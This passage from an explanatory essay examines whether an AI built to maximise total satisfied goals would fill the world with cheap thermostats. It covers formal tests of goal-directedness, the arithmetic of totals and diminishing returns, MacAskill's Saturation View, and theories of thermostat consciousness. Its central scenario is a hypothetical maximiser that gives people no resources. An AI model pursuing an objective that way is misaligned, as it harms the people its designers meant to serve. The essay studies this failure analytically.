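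The philosopher John Searle (1980) argued against McCarthy in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this must be false. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, and nervous or secure, and Searle saw nothing like this in a "hunk of metal on the wall". He also argued that a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats and most other machines could not explain what makes minds special. He suggested that people talk as if thermostats perceive things because tools extend human purposes.

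McCarthy replied that he had never said all machines have beliefs. He thought we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what we know about it, as it sometimes is with thermostats. Telling a child that a candle will fool the thermostat, for example, makes good use of what the child already understands about minds. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need the system for them alone.

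Searle is right that McCarthy's criteria do not show that a thermostat believes things in the way a person does. But the designers in the thermostat case need only a workable rule for finding goals, and McCarthy offers one. Searle's remark about tools suggests counting the purposes of whoever uses the thermostat instead. A householder's wish for a warm room would then count once, however many thermostats they installed. In a world without people, thermostats would add nothing to the count unless the agent's own purposes counted too.

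Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. He calls this method the intentional stance. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to, but we already knew it would, so the supposition adds nothing. With people, the intentional stance is often the only practical method. A thermostat is more like the lectern than like a person, because an engineer can easily predict its behaviour from its wiring. Someone could also connect the same mechanism to a tank to control the water level, so its internal states are barely about temperature. Still, Dennett does not think real beliefs suddenly appear at any point between thermostats and people.

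Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that Dennett should be stricter. He proposes a "unity condition", which allows us to explain behaviour by wants and beliefs only if this brings together episodes that otherwise have little in common. An animal that finds food in many ways, in response to many different cues, meets the condition, because in each episode it does something likely to get it food. But if an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, we can describe this completely as a response to a stimulus, and saying that it wants food adds nothing. The same is true of a thermostat. Bennett accepts that the condition is a matter of degree, but he thinks that some things do not meet it at all.

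### Formal tests

The maximiser in the thermostat case needs a goal test that it can calculate. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to provide almost exactly what its designers want, a formula that finds the preferences in a physical world and adds them up. The world in his model is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change state according to fixed rules. For any structure s in this world and any utility function u, he uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that u is the structure's goal:

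P(u given s) = P(s given u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(s given u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked structure s. P(u) is how plausible the goal is in itself, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for functions with shorter descriptions. P(s) is the overall probability of the structure. A function tailored to one object tends to need a long description, so it starts with a low P(u). If many structures would serve a goal equally well, P(s given u) is also low for each one. Oesterheld intends meaningless structures to end up with utility functions that score every history of the world the same and so don't affect any decision.

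A structure's welfare in a history h is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities:

W(s) = Σ P(u given s) × u(h)

The value of the whole history is the sum of W over every structure at every time. Oesterheld does not apply the formula to a thermostat, but a thermostat would probably get some weight, because "Keep the temperature near 20°C" is a short description and few random arrangements of matter would do it. He warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories, which is what happens in the thermostat case. The formula is uncomputable, so nobody can run it to check.

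*Agents and Devices*, which treats the thermostat as a borderline case, uses Bayes' theorem to compare two ways of describing a system. A device description lists what the system does in response to each input. An agent description gives a goal and works out what the system should do to achieve it. The two kinds of description start with equal probability, and in one version each extra bit of length halves a description's weight. Suppose that both descriptions predict a thermostat perfectly, and that the device description is 10 bits long and the agent description 11. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then

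2⁻¹¹ / (2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹¹) = 1/3

If the lengths are swapped, the probability is 2/3. A small change in the language of the descriptions could therefore determine whether billions of thermostats count as having goals. The answer is clearer for the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that chooses moves directly from the board. It is as reactive as a thermostat, but a mechanical description of it would mostly be a long list of numbers, and describing it as having the goal of winning is much simpler.

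Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this kind of test considers only what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting it. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse starts going left, so it counts as an agent.

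A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. For most AI systems that learn by trial and error, they likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished system if it can no longer learn. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition for AI and calls it functional, to keep it separate from questions about experience.

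In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how much better we can predict its choices if we assume that it pursues a certain utility function, more or less competently, than if we guess at random. For one decision between two options, a random guess has an average log-probability of −0.69. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on a liking for cheese has an average log-probability of −0.50, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. An object with only one option, such as a rock, scores 0.

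MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss thermostats, but a thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one would also score 0.69 per decision. A thermostat wired backwards would get the same score, because the measure treats consistently bad performance as just as unlikely to be an accident as consistently good performance. The score also depends on what the utility function is about. If the function can refer to the system's own actions, every system with fixed responses gets the maximum score, so they recommend leaving actions out.

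They also prove that a system scores zero if it cannot affect what its utility function is about. The thermostat world that takes the fewest resources to build has no heaters, since the agent sets each thermostat to the temperature around it. Such a thermostat cannot affect its temperature, so it has no goal on this measure, and the agent would have to give it a working heater before it could count. McCarthy would be more generous. He wanted to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone cuts its wires to the furnace, because saying so helps us repair it.

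Abel and colleagues doubt that any test can settle the matter without relying on the tester's own assumptions. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts to its circumstances. They argue philosophically, without a formal proof, that each of these depends on a choice. We could draw the thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall or include the heater. We could say that it adapts because it responds to temperature, or that it doesn't because its rule never changes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system.

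Some recent work on agency excludes thermostats by requiring more than a feedback loop. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* requires a system to deliberate using a model of the world. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that we cannot identify agents by behaviour alone, and that a thermostat "merely reacts" because it cannot evaluate alternatives. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives the thermostat partial credit for sensing the effects of its own switching but places it below the minimum standard for an agent.

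### What a stricter definition costs

Whether premise 2 is true depends on which of these definitions the designers choose.

| What a goal requires | Does a thermostat have one? |
|---|---|
| The behaviour fits some utility function | Yes, and so does a rock |
| A few beliefs and a goal explain the behaviour (McCarthy) | Yes |
| A simple utility function makes the structure likely (Oesterheld) | Probably, to some degree |
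| A utility function predicts choices better than chance (MacDermott and colleagues) | Yes, if it can affect the temperature |
| The agent description is the simpler one (*Agents and Devices*) | Borderline |
| The system would adapt if its actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No, unless we include its design process |
| The goal unifies otherwise unrelated behaviour (Bennett) | No |
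| The system deliberates using a model of the world | No |

The designers wanted to include both animals and minds that do not exist yet, so they have a reason to choose one of the broader definitions. A stricter one would exclude more than thermostats. Under Bennett's condition, the animal with the tentacles does not want food. If goals require deliberation, a newborn baby's hunger might not count. Under the definition of Kenton and colleagues, an AI system that has finished learning generally has no goals of its own, however capable it is. The designers might accept some of these exclusions, but they would need ethical reasons, which a formal test does not supply.

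A stricter definition may also give less protection than they expect, because the agent will look for whatever meets it using the fewest resources. An ordinary thermostat fails the test of Kenton and colleagues because it cannot respond when a cooler replaces the heater. Suppose the agent adds a small part that reverses the switch whenever switching on makes the room colder. The new device would adapt to the cooler, so it seems to pass, and it needs only slightly more resources. Bennett's condition is harder to meet, because the device would need many different ways to warm the room and have to choose among them in response to many different cues. But a small robot could do this, and satisfying it would still take far fewer resources than satisfying a person.

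## Why maximising a total produces endless copies

Premise 3 of the thermostat argument is that a maximiser of a total fills the world with copies of whatever counts towards that total and takes the fewest resources to make. The premise follows mostly from arithmetic and holds for anything a designer might count, including happy people, so it is a problem for ethics as well as for the design of AI systems.

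### One kind takes all the resources

Suppose an agent has R units of resource and can make several kinds of item. An item of kind i costs cᵢ units and adds vᵢ to the score. If the agent makes nᵢ items of each kind, it maximises

V = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + nₖvₖ

while keeping the total cost, n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + … + nₖcₖ, within R.

Each unit of resource that goes to kind i adds vᵢ/cᵢ to the score. The agent can therefore raise the score by moving any unit from a kind with a lower ratio to the kind with the highest. Each copy adds as much as the one before, so the agent continues until the best kind has all the resources. Someone filling a sack with gold dust and silver dust follows the same rule but turns to silver when the gold runs out, whereas an agent that can manufacture more of the best kind has no need to switch.

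Some invented numbers show how lopsided the result can be. Suppose the agent has 1,000,000 units of resource. Creating a person and keeping them alive and content takes 1,000 units, and each person has 100 satisfied goals. Making a thermostat takes 0.01 units, and each thermostat has one satisfied goal. Thermostats therefore yield 100 satisfied goals per unit, compared with 0.1 for people.

The agent can use all its resources to make either 1,000 people, for a score of 100,000, or 100,000,000 thermostats, for a score of 100,000,000. An even split scores 50,050,000, almost all of it from the thermostats. Each time the agent replaces a person with thermostats, it loses 100 satisfied goals and gains 100,000.

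Giving a thermostat's goal less weight than a human's prevents this outcome only if the weight is below 1/1,000 of a human's. A designer who gave thermostats a weight of 1%, perhaps to allow for a small chance that they have experiences, would still get a world of nothing but thermostats. The threshold also falls as the agent's engineering improves. If a thermostat takes only 0.001 units to make, its weight has to be below 1/10,000 for the agent to choose people instead.

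The agent would build whatever had the most satisfied goals per unit of resources, whether or not that was a thermostat. It would choose a mind running on a computer over thermostats if that mind had 100 satisfied goals and used less than one unit. If two kinds had the same ratio, the agent would be indifferent between them and might make a mixture. If it ran out of the metal that thermostats need, it would build whatever had the next best ratio using the remaining resources. People would get resources only when nothing else that counts needed fewer resources per satisfied goal.

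### Diminishing returns

A natural fix is to make the billionth thermostat add less than the first. The designers could total the satisfied goals of each kind separately and put each total through a curve that flattens as it rises. The shape of the curve determines whether this saves the people.

Suppose each kind contributes the square root of its total. If x units go to people and y to thermostats, the agent maximises

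√(0.1x) + √(100y)

The best split gives people and thermostats resources in the ratio 0.1 to 100. People get about 0.1% of the total, or 999 units, just short of the amount needed to make one person. If the agent has to make whole people, it makes exactly one. That world scores about 10,005, compared with 10,000 for a world with no people.

The square root flattens too slowly to stop the agent from favouring thermostats. One unit of resource satisfies 1,000 times as many thermostat goals as human goals, so the agent gives people more resources only when satisfying one more thermostat goal adds less than a thousandth as much to the total as satisfying one more human goal.

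A curve with a ceiling can do this. Suppose a kind with s satisfied goals contributes

50,000(1 − e^(−s/50,000))

This is close to s when s is small, and levels off at 50,000. Let p be the number of satisfied human goals and t the number of satisfied thermostats. At the best split, one more unit of resource adds the same amount to the score wherever it goes:

0.1e^(−p/50,000) = 100e^(−t/50,000)

So t exceeds p by 50,000 × ln(1,000), or about 345,000. Given the budget, p is about 99,600 and t about 445,000. The thermostats take about 0.4% of the resources, and the rest goes to people. Thermostats still supply more than half of the score, but their contribution gets so close to its ceiling with so few resources that the agent has little reason to make more.

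The height of the ceiling matters too. If it is 50 million instead of 50,000, thermostats never get close enough to it, and people get nothing. A logarithm has no ceiling, but it does much better than the square root. Needing 1,000 times fewer resources adds roughly a constant to the thermostats' logarithm, so it hardly affects the split.

| How each kind's total counts | Resources for people | People | Thermostats |
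|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 0% | 0 | 100 million |
| Square root | 0.1% | 1 | 99.9 million |
| Logarithm, ln(1 + s) | 50% | about 500 | about 50 million |
| Ceiling of 50,000 | 99.6% | about 996 | about 445,000 |
| Ceiling of 50 million | 0% | 0 | 100 million |

These results all assume that thermostats count as one kind. If the designers' rule treats devices with different set points as different kinds, each set point gets its own ceiling of 50,000. The agent can then make 290 kinds of thermostat, one for every tenth of a degree from 5.0°C to 33.9°C. That is just enough kinds for the agent to make no people at all, because no kind of thermostat gets close enough to its ceiling for the agent to prefer making a person. The agent would still make no people if each person counted as a separate kind, because even the first goals of a new kind of person add only 0.1 per unit of resource.

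Defining kinds broadly also causes a problem. If all people share one ceiling, satisfying a goal of the last person in the example adds only about 14% as much value as satisfying one of the first person's did. Many people would find that offensive, since the last person cares about their goals just as much. A rule with diminishing returns therefore needs a principled account of which things are alike and why likeness should reduce their value.

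### The monoculture problem

Even if the designers exclude thermostats and the agent counts only the welfare of beings that certainly have it, the agent still has a reason to make copies. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem in *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from the research organisation Forethought. The draft grew out of his work with another philosopher, Christian Tarsney.

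MacAskill compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, a vast number of individuals lead very good and very different lives, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off individual in Variety and lives the same life from start to finish. MacAskill finds Variety better, but he shows that two widely accepted principles imply the opposite. A version with three people goes like this:

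1. In Variety, three different people have welfare levels of 98, 99 and 100.
2. Keep the same people and the same kinds of life, but raise everyone's welfare to 100. According to the Pareto principle, a world is better if it has the same individuals, someone is better off and nobody is worse off. So this world is better than Variety.
3. In Homogeneity, three identical people each have welfare 100. According to the Anonymity principle, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each welfare level. So Homogeneity is exactly as good as the world in step 2.
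4. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

The proof applies to more than the total view, which ranks worlds by total welfare. Homogeneity also has the higher average, and everyone in it is equally well off, so egalitarians should like it too. Nobody has had to make this choice yet, because attempts to make people uniform have usually made them worse off. Digital minds could change that, since a future civilisation might search for the mind with the most welfare per unit of resource and then copy it perfectly.

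Diminishing returns to population size do not solve the problem of endless copies. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe variable value views, which multiply average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. These views make extra lives less valuable in a large population, but they depend only on the number of lives at each welfare level, so identical lives count the same as different ones.

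Nor would an average necessarily remove the incentive to copy. Suppose that N beings whom the agent cannot affect have average welfare c, and the agent adds n beings with welfare w. The average then changes by

n(w − c)/(N + n)

If N is much larger than n, this is almost proportional to n, so every copy above the existing average adds nearly as much as the last. Tarsney and Thomas prove that average and variable value views both agree with a simple sum of this kind when the unaffected population is large enough. They argue that the actual unaffected population, which includes past humans and animals and perhaps distant aliens, is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present human population.

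Some critics deny that identical lives could have so much welfare. One reader of Forethought's newsletter points out that if everyone is a copy of one person, the friends that person remembers do not exist. On theories that value real relationships, the copies are badly off. Another reader, commenting on MacAskill's later replies, accepts this but notes that the agent could copy whole communities instead, and finds a galaxy full of identical, improved Earths much less objectionable. The copying argument would then still hold, but for communities rather than individuals.

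The newsletter's readers also asked why several ways of living could not be equally efficient. They could be, but an exact tie would be a coincidence, and a maximiser would act on even a tiny difference.

### Types, similarity and bounded returns

MacAskill's solution, the Saturation View, gives variety a value of its own. He argues that most people who could live for an extraordinarily long time would not choose to repeat their single best moment forever, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored, and that the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. He also asks readers to imagine a wonderful kind of moment that nobody ever experiences because the world contains only copies of a very slightly better one.

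Forethought's draft imagines all possible types of experience on something like a colour wheel, with similar types close together. Each good experience shines a light on its own type and its near neighbours, and a better experience shines more strongly. As a spot gets brighter, additional light makes less difference, and no spot can exceed a maximum brightness. Leaving out bad experiences, the value of a world is

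V = ∫ C(s) φ(I(s)) ds

Here I(s) is the welfare of all the experiences at or near type s, with closer ones counting for more. The function φ rises from 0 towards 1, flattening as it rises. C(s) is the most value that type s can contribute. Bad experiences have their own light, which the draft subtracts. The basic units could instead be whole lives, but MacAskill leans towards experiences, partly because counting lives would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones.

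The draft's toy version uses a three-by-three grid with φ(x) = x/(x + 1). An experience in one of the eight outer squares spreads its welfare equally over that square and all the squares touching it. The central square is for experiences that are barely good, and their welfare goes only to that square.

Suppose a world has 36 units of welfare, all of the type in the middle of the top row. That type reaches six squares, so each square gets 6 units and has a brightness of 6/7. The total is about 5.1, and adding more copies can never bring it to 6. If half the welfare belongs to the type in the middle of the bottom row instead, all nine squares receive light and the total is about 7.1. The second world is better, though it has the same amount of welfare. The total for a world of barely good experiences can never reach 1, however many it contains.

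The last result lets MacAskill avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. If a thermostat had some faint positive welfare, enough thermostats would be better than any population of people for the same reason. On the Saturation View, barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the wheel, so the value of a world of such thermostats would soon approach its limit as more were added.

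The ceiling also discourages reckless bets. A maximiser of total welfare would give up a wonderful future for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough one. With a ceiling, that chance is worth at most a trillionth as much as the best possible world.

Measuring similarity by degrees deals with the 290 kinds of thermostat, because devices set to 20.0°C and 20.1°C would be very close together and would share most of their light. In a follow-up post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill stresses that copies are far from worthless. A second blissful life adds almost as much value as the first, and it makes hardly any difference whether it is an exact copy or has a background object in a slightly different colour. He contrasts this with the theory that identical experiences are a single experience. On that theory, an exact copy adds nothing but a trivially altered one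 adds its full value, so the best future might contain endless lives that differ only in the colour of some object.

Returns need to start diminishing early enough to affect what the agent does. MacAskill prefers a version in which they barely diminish until there are astronomical numbers of near-copies, so that the view agrees with the total view in ordinary cases. Under that version, an agent with modest resources would put everything into the single most efficient type, much as it does with the ceiling of 50 million.

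### Who benefits from variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better, because going from Homogeneity to Variety makes someone worse off and nobody better off. We could tell the person who loses that the universe is now more varied, but no one in it enjoys that variety. Thornley cites Bostrom's remark that a utopia should be judged by how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

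MacAskill replies that the value of variety belongs to the pattern of the world as a whole and was never meant to be a benefit to anyone. If Thornley's principle rules this out, it also rules out any value that nature, art or knowledge might have apart from their effects on welfare. MacAskill also returns to the example of someone who chooses a varied life over endless repetition of their best moment. Some of their future moments will be less good than they could have been, but this is no real ground for complaint, because the life as a whole is richer. Utilitarians often say that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, so they should judge a world in the same way.

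Critics have disputed the comparison with a single life. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the follow-up post, *The Saturation View: some responses*, objects that people judge their lives by the shape of the whole, not by adding up good moments, and that a world need not have a shape in that sense. Another says that, given a choice between an amazing experience and a lesser one, with no memory of having had either before, they would choose the amazing one every time. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The Saturation View*, a critic suspects that people count dullness twice. They enjoy variety, so they imagine that the identical lives must be dull, although the welfare figures in the example already account for any dullness.

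These criticisms weaken the argument from a single life, but they do not refute someone who accepts the welfare figures and still prefers Variety. MacAskill accepts that his view will not persuade people who lack that preference. The dispute matters less for thermostats, because Thornley can welcome a universe full of identical excellent lives, each good for the person living it, and still reject the thermostat world if nothing is good for a thermostat.

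### Distant copies

A second group of objections arises because, on the Saturation View, the value of an experience depends on what exists elsewhere. This violates separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice should make no difference to which option is better. In the standard example, it seems absurd that the welfare of the ancient Egyptians should help determine whether it is good to have a child today.

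Tarsney, Geruso and Spears raise a version of this objection to a different theory, which adds up the average welfare of each generation. They argue that the theory escapes only the most literal form of the objection, because the value of a new life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant. On the Saturation View, which Tarsney helped to develop, the value of a new life also depends on such lives.

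In Forethought's draft, MacAskill argues that anyone who values variety must give up separability, because whether a life adds variety depends on what other lives there are. He tries to limit this dependence by having each experience light up only a tiny part of the wheel. Two small populations will then usually light different parts, so their combined value is the sum of their separate values. The Egyptians would matter to a decision today only if there had been enormous numbers of them and the new lives were very similar to theirs. He thinks it would be natural to prefer something new if trillions of exact copies of Egyptian society had already existed.

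The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum grants that the problem rarely arises in ordinary cases, but finds this unpersuasive because the Repugnant Conclusion also needs enormous numbers, and MacAskill still counts it against the total view. The critic adds that the value of helping someone on Earth could depend on aliens too far away for anyone ever to observe.

The objection is more serious for suffering. In the toy grid, the first unit of suffering in a square lowers the value of the world by 0.5, but when there are already 1,000 units, one more lowers it by about a millionth. On this view, if a world already contains enough similar suffering, adding a vast amount more along with one barely good new life can be better than doing nothing. The victims would suffer just as much as if they were the only ones. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers such difficulties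 the strongest argument against his view. He could remove the limit on how bad suffering can be, but then a minuscule chance of even greater suffering could outweigh an almost certain utopia. He replies that every view with a lower limit on value has similar implications if it ranks gambles by expected value. He would also set the limit so low that the problem arises only among astronomical numbers of near-copies.

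An infinite universe might contain every type of experience infinitely many times. Every part of the wheel would then be at full brightness, and nothing anyone did could make the world better or worse. One reader of Forethought's newsletter concludes that murder would make no difference to the value of such a world. Our universe may be like this, according to the draft. MacAskill leans towards measuring brightness with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. One more good life would then still add value, but the amount would be smaller than any ordinary positive number.

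The same reader describes a case in which many people have already lived lives of perfect bliss, but nobody has ever eaten an M&M or anything like it. Giving one person the first M&M could then be better than giving infinitely many others the same kind of bliss. MacAskill's restrictions make such cases rare, because there would already have to be an extraordinary number of blissful lives, but they do not rule them out.

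### Drawing the map

The Saturation View depends on how its map of types is drawn, including how far apart the types are, how much each can contribute and how much of the map is within reach of barely good experiences. MacAskill acknowledges that these features need not describe anything independent of ethics. For now, readers can treat them as mathematical structures he chose because they give plausible answers.

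Several critics think MacAskill assumes what he needs to prove when he limits the types of barely good experience. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one calls the limit an ad hoc patch, since there might be more ways for a life to be barely good than for it to be excellent. A LessWrong commenter suggests that the number of distinct experiences could grow exponentially with the number of neurons, allowing an immense variety of barely good lives. MacAskill's draft offers some independent support for the limit. A bike ride can be barely enjoyable, but an experience of creative insight or of the sublime cannot, so some types of experience have no barely good form. This argument works better for single experiences than for whole lives. A life that alternates between ecstasy and agony can be barely worth living overall and still include almost every type of experience, and MacAskill accepts that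 a huge population of such lives could be better than a smaller one of excellent lives.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to drawing the map at all. It agrees that varied lives are better than optimised copies, but argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, as John Stuart Mill argued in defending "experiments in living". Nobody can score forms of life that have yet to be invented. This does not show that variety has no value in itself, and a theory could leave parts of its map blank. The objection is more serious for anyone who wants to give the formula to a maximiser, because the agent needs a value for every type it might create, including types no human has considered. If the map places some device that takes few resources to make far from everything else, and gives it even a modest share of the possible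 value, the agent will make that device in large numbers before it makes another person.

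## Whether a thermostat could be conscious

Thermostats belong on MacAskill's map of experiences only if they have experiences. Premise 4 of the thermostat argument, that nothing matters to a thermostat, is much easier to defend if they don't, as most people assume. But researchers have no agreed test for experience, and one leading theory of consciousness implies that some devices as simple as a thermostat are slightly conscious.

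### What phenomenal consciousness is

Philosophers call subjective experience phenomenal consciousness. David Chalmers (1995) explains experience using Thomas Nagel's idea that there is "something it is like" to be a conscious organism. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache, but presumably not to be a bowl of chicken soup, an example from Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Weirdness of the World*.

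People also use the word "consciousness" for various abilities. Chalmers lists several, including telling stimuli apart and reacting to them, reporting one's own mental states, focusing attention and deliberately controlling behaviour. He calls explaining these abilities the "easy problems" because scientists know roughly how to go about it, although he expects the work to take a century or two. The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies any of these abilities. A thermostat has a very simple form of the first ability, since it distinguishes cold rooms from warm rooms and reacts, but that alone does not tell us whether it feels anything.

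Ned Block similarly distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, speech and action. Someone who glances at a dozen letters may feel that they saw them all yet be able to name only about four. Some researchers conclude from this that people experience more than they can report. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, credit Block with showing that the step from "globally available" to "felt" needs an argument. They are less convinced that phenomenal consciousness is a separate kind of consciousness, because no measurement could establish that it occurs without access.

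A thermostat's temperature reading is available to the only action it can take, so if experience is just a kind of access to information, we need to know how much access is enough. If experience is something more, we could know everything about the thermostat's wiring and still not know whether it has experiences.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers discusses thermostats in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* Lloyd had proposed a small neural network, which distinguishes the sounds of English, as a model of conscious experience. Chalmers asks why a thermostat could not also be a model, since it too takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. If a model with five units can teach us about consciousness, a model with one unit should too.

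He then looks for something that conscious beings have and thermostats lack. He rules out the ability to report experiences, because dogs and cats seem to have experiences without reporting them. Requiring introspection also seems too demanding. People experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about those experiences, and a dog might see perfectly well without any concept of seeing. Appealing to complexity doesn't help either. Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction do, so consciousness would presumably require it for some further function, and nobody has identified that function.

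To Chalmers, the essential features of human colour vision seem to be that the brain distinguishes colours and makes this information available for controlling behaviour. A thermostat does the same with temperature. He concludes that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers develops the idea into a tentative theory on which information has a physical side and an experiential side. His thermostat can heat, cool or do nothing, so it has three information states and would have three different experiences. He suggests imagining an unarticulated "flash" of experience without any thought, rather than a feeling of warmth or cold. Even comparing the experiences to seeing black, white and grey would credit them with too much structure.

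Chalmers supports the idea that a thermostat could be conscious by considering progressively simpler animals. Dogs and mice seem to be conscious. Perception gets simpler as we move on to lizards, fish and slugs, but there is no obvious point at which experience should stop. If it stopped abruptly in an animal that still perceived a good deal, there would be a sudden jump from complex experience to none. If it faded faster than perception did, some animals would perceive many things but have almost no experience. Chalmers finds it more natural that experience becomes simpler along with perception and reaches its simplest form in something like a thermostat. He also finds it odd that a system with n elements could lack experience when one with n + 1 elements has it. We can dismiss the same puzzle about how many hairs make a person bald, because "bald" is vague, but he doubts that it can be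 vague whether a system has any experience at all.

Some people deny that a thermostat could be conscious because engineers can explain how thermostats work without appealing to consciousness. Chalmers replies that we could explain brains the same way if we understood them completely.

He does not claim to have shown that thermostats are conscious. He calls the question of panpsychism, the view that experience or something like it is everywhere, "very much open". He is much more confident that experience is an additional feature of the world, connected to physical processes by laws of nature. His intuition is that only some kinds of information come with experience, possibly including a thermostat's. He also allows that thermostats might have only "protophenomenal" properties, which are unfamiliar and make up experience when they combine in the right way.

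The argument from elimination shows that we cannot yet name the ingredient that thermostats lack, which is weak evidence that there is no such ingredient. Flames consume fuel, grow and spread, so an eighteenth-century chemist might have struggled to say what a mouse has that a flame lacks. The chemist still should not have concluded that flames were probably alive. The argument about scale is stronger, but it would be weakened if experience is made of simpler ingredients, called protophenomenal properties. Experience could then appear gradually, as Chalmers acknowledges, and thermostats might have the ingredients without the experience.

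The argument also applies to rocks. A rock expands and contracts with temperature, so it contains information states. Chalmers accepts that some experience would then be associated with a rock, although he would attribute it to systems within the rock.

Chalmers does not know whether a thermostat that stays in one state would have any experience, but his intuition is that some activity is necessary. In the thermostat world that takes the fewest resources, every device stays at its set point and never switches anything, so even someone who agrees with Chalmers about household thermostats could doubt that these have any experience.

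### How a simple device gets a score

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a more definite answer. It starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being specific and unified, and describes what a physical system must be like to have the same features. Φ (phi) measures how much information the whole system carries about its own past and future beyond what its separate parts carry.

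*Qualia* introduces the idea with a photodiode, a simple light sensor, in front of a screen that switches between light and dark. The photodiode distinguishes two possibilities, which gives one bit of information. A person who sees the light screen rules out a vast number of other experiences, including every frame of every possible film. A camera with a million photodiodes can also distinguish an enormous number of images, but each photodiode works independently, so the information is not integrated.

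A simplified version of Φ is easy to calculate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, divides a system into parts A and B and measures how much each affects the other:

Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

EI(A→B) is the uncertainty, in bits, about B's next state when A's present state is random and B's is fixed. Suppose A and B are single elements that can be on or off, and each copies the other's last state. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* calls this arguably the simplest "integrated" system. If A is random, B is equally likely to be on or off next, which is one bit of uncertainty. The same is true in the other direction, so the total is two bits. There is only one way to divide two elements, so this is also the system's Φ. For a larger system, we calculate Φ across the division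 where the parts affect each other least, after adjusting for their size.

In a basic thermostat, the sensor affects the switch, but the switch does not directly affect the sensor, so Aaronson's formula gives the thermostat 1 + 0 = 1 bit. He reports that Tononi "cheerfully accepts" that thermostats have small but nonzero levels of consciousness. Romain Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, also takes Tononi's theory to imply that a thermostat is conscious.

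The 2014 version of the theory is stricter. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* compares two kinds of photodiode. In the first, a detector passes its signal to an output and gets nothing back. The theory requires each element to have both a cause and an effect within the system, so this photodiode has no experience. In the second, the detector has three inputs, two from outside and one from a second element called the predictor, and it turns on when at least two of them are active. When light turns the detector on, the detector activates the predictor, which makes the detector more sensitive at the next step. This photodiode has a Φ of 1 and is "minimally conscious".

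A light sensor would have exactly the same experience as a temperature sensor with the same wiring, so its experience has nothing to do with light. The paper roughly describes that experience as "it is like this rather than not like this".

Whether a thermostat is conscious on this version therefore depends on its wiring. The feedback loop through the air of the room creates no feedback inside the device. But some electronic thermostats feed the state of the switch back into the sensor circuit to create a gap between the temperatures at which they switch on and off, much as the predictor changes the sensitivity of the detector. Such a thermostat might score above zero, while one without internal feedback scores zero even if it controls the room equally well.

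In practice, nobody can use Φ to check whether a thermostat is conscious. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that no one has computed Φ for any real physical system. Doing so requires searching every way of dividing the system into units and moments of time, and for many of these the formula has no unique answer because the future depends on the past as well as the present. The calculations for photodiodes treat each element as indivisible, but a real transistor is made of a huge number of particles.

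Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, attach little importance to very small conscious systems. They expect many tiny ones to exist outside the main system in a brain, but call them "ontological dust" and describe them as not conscious "in any meaningful way".

### Grids that could outscore brains

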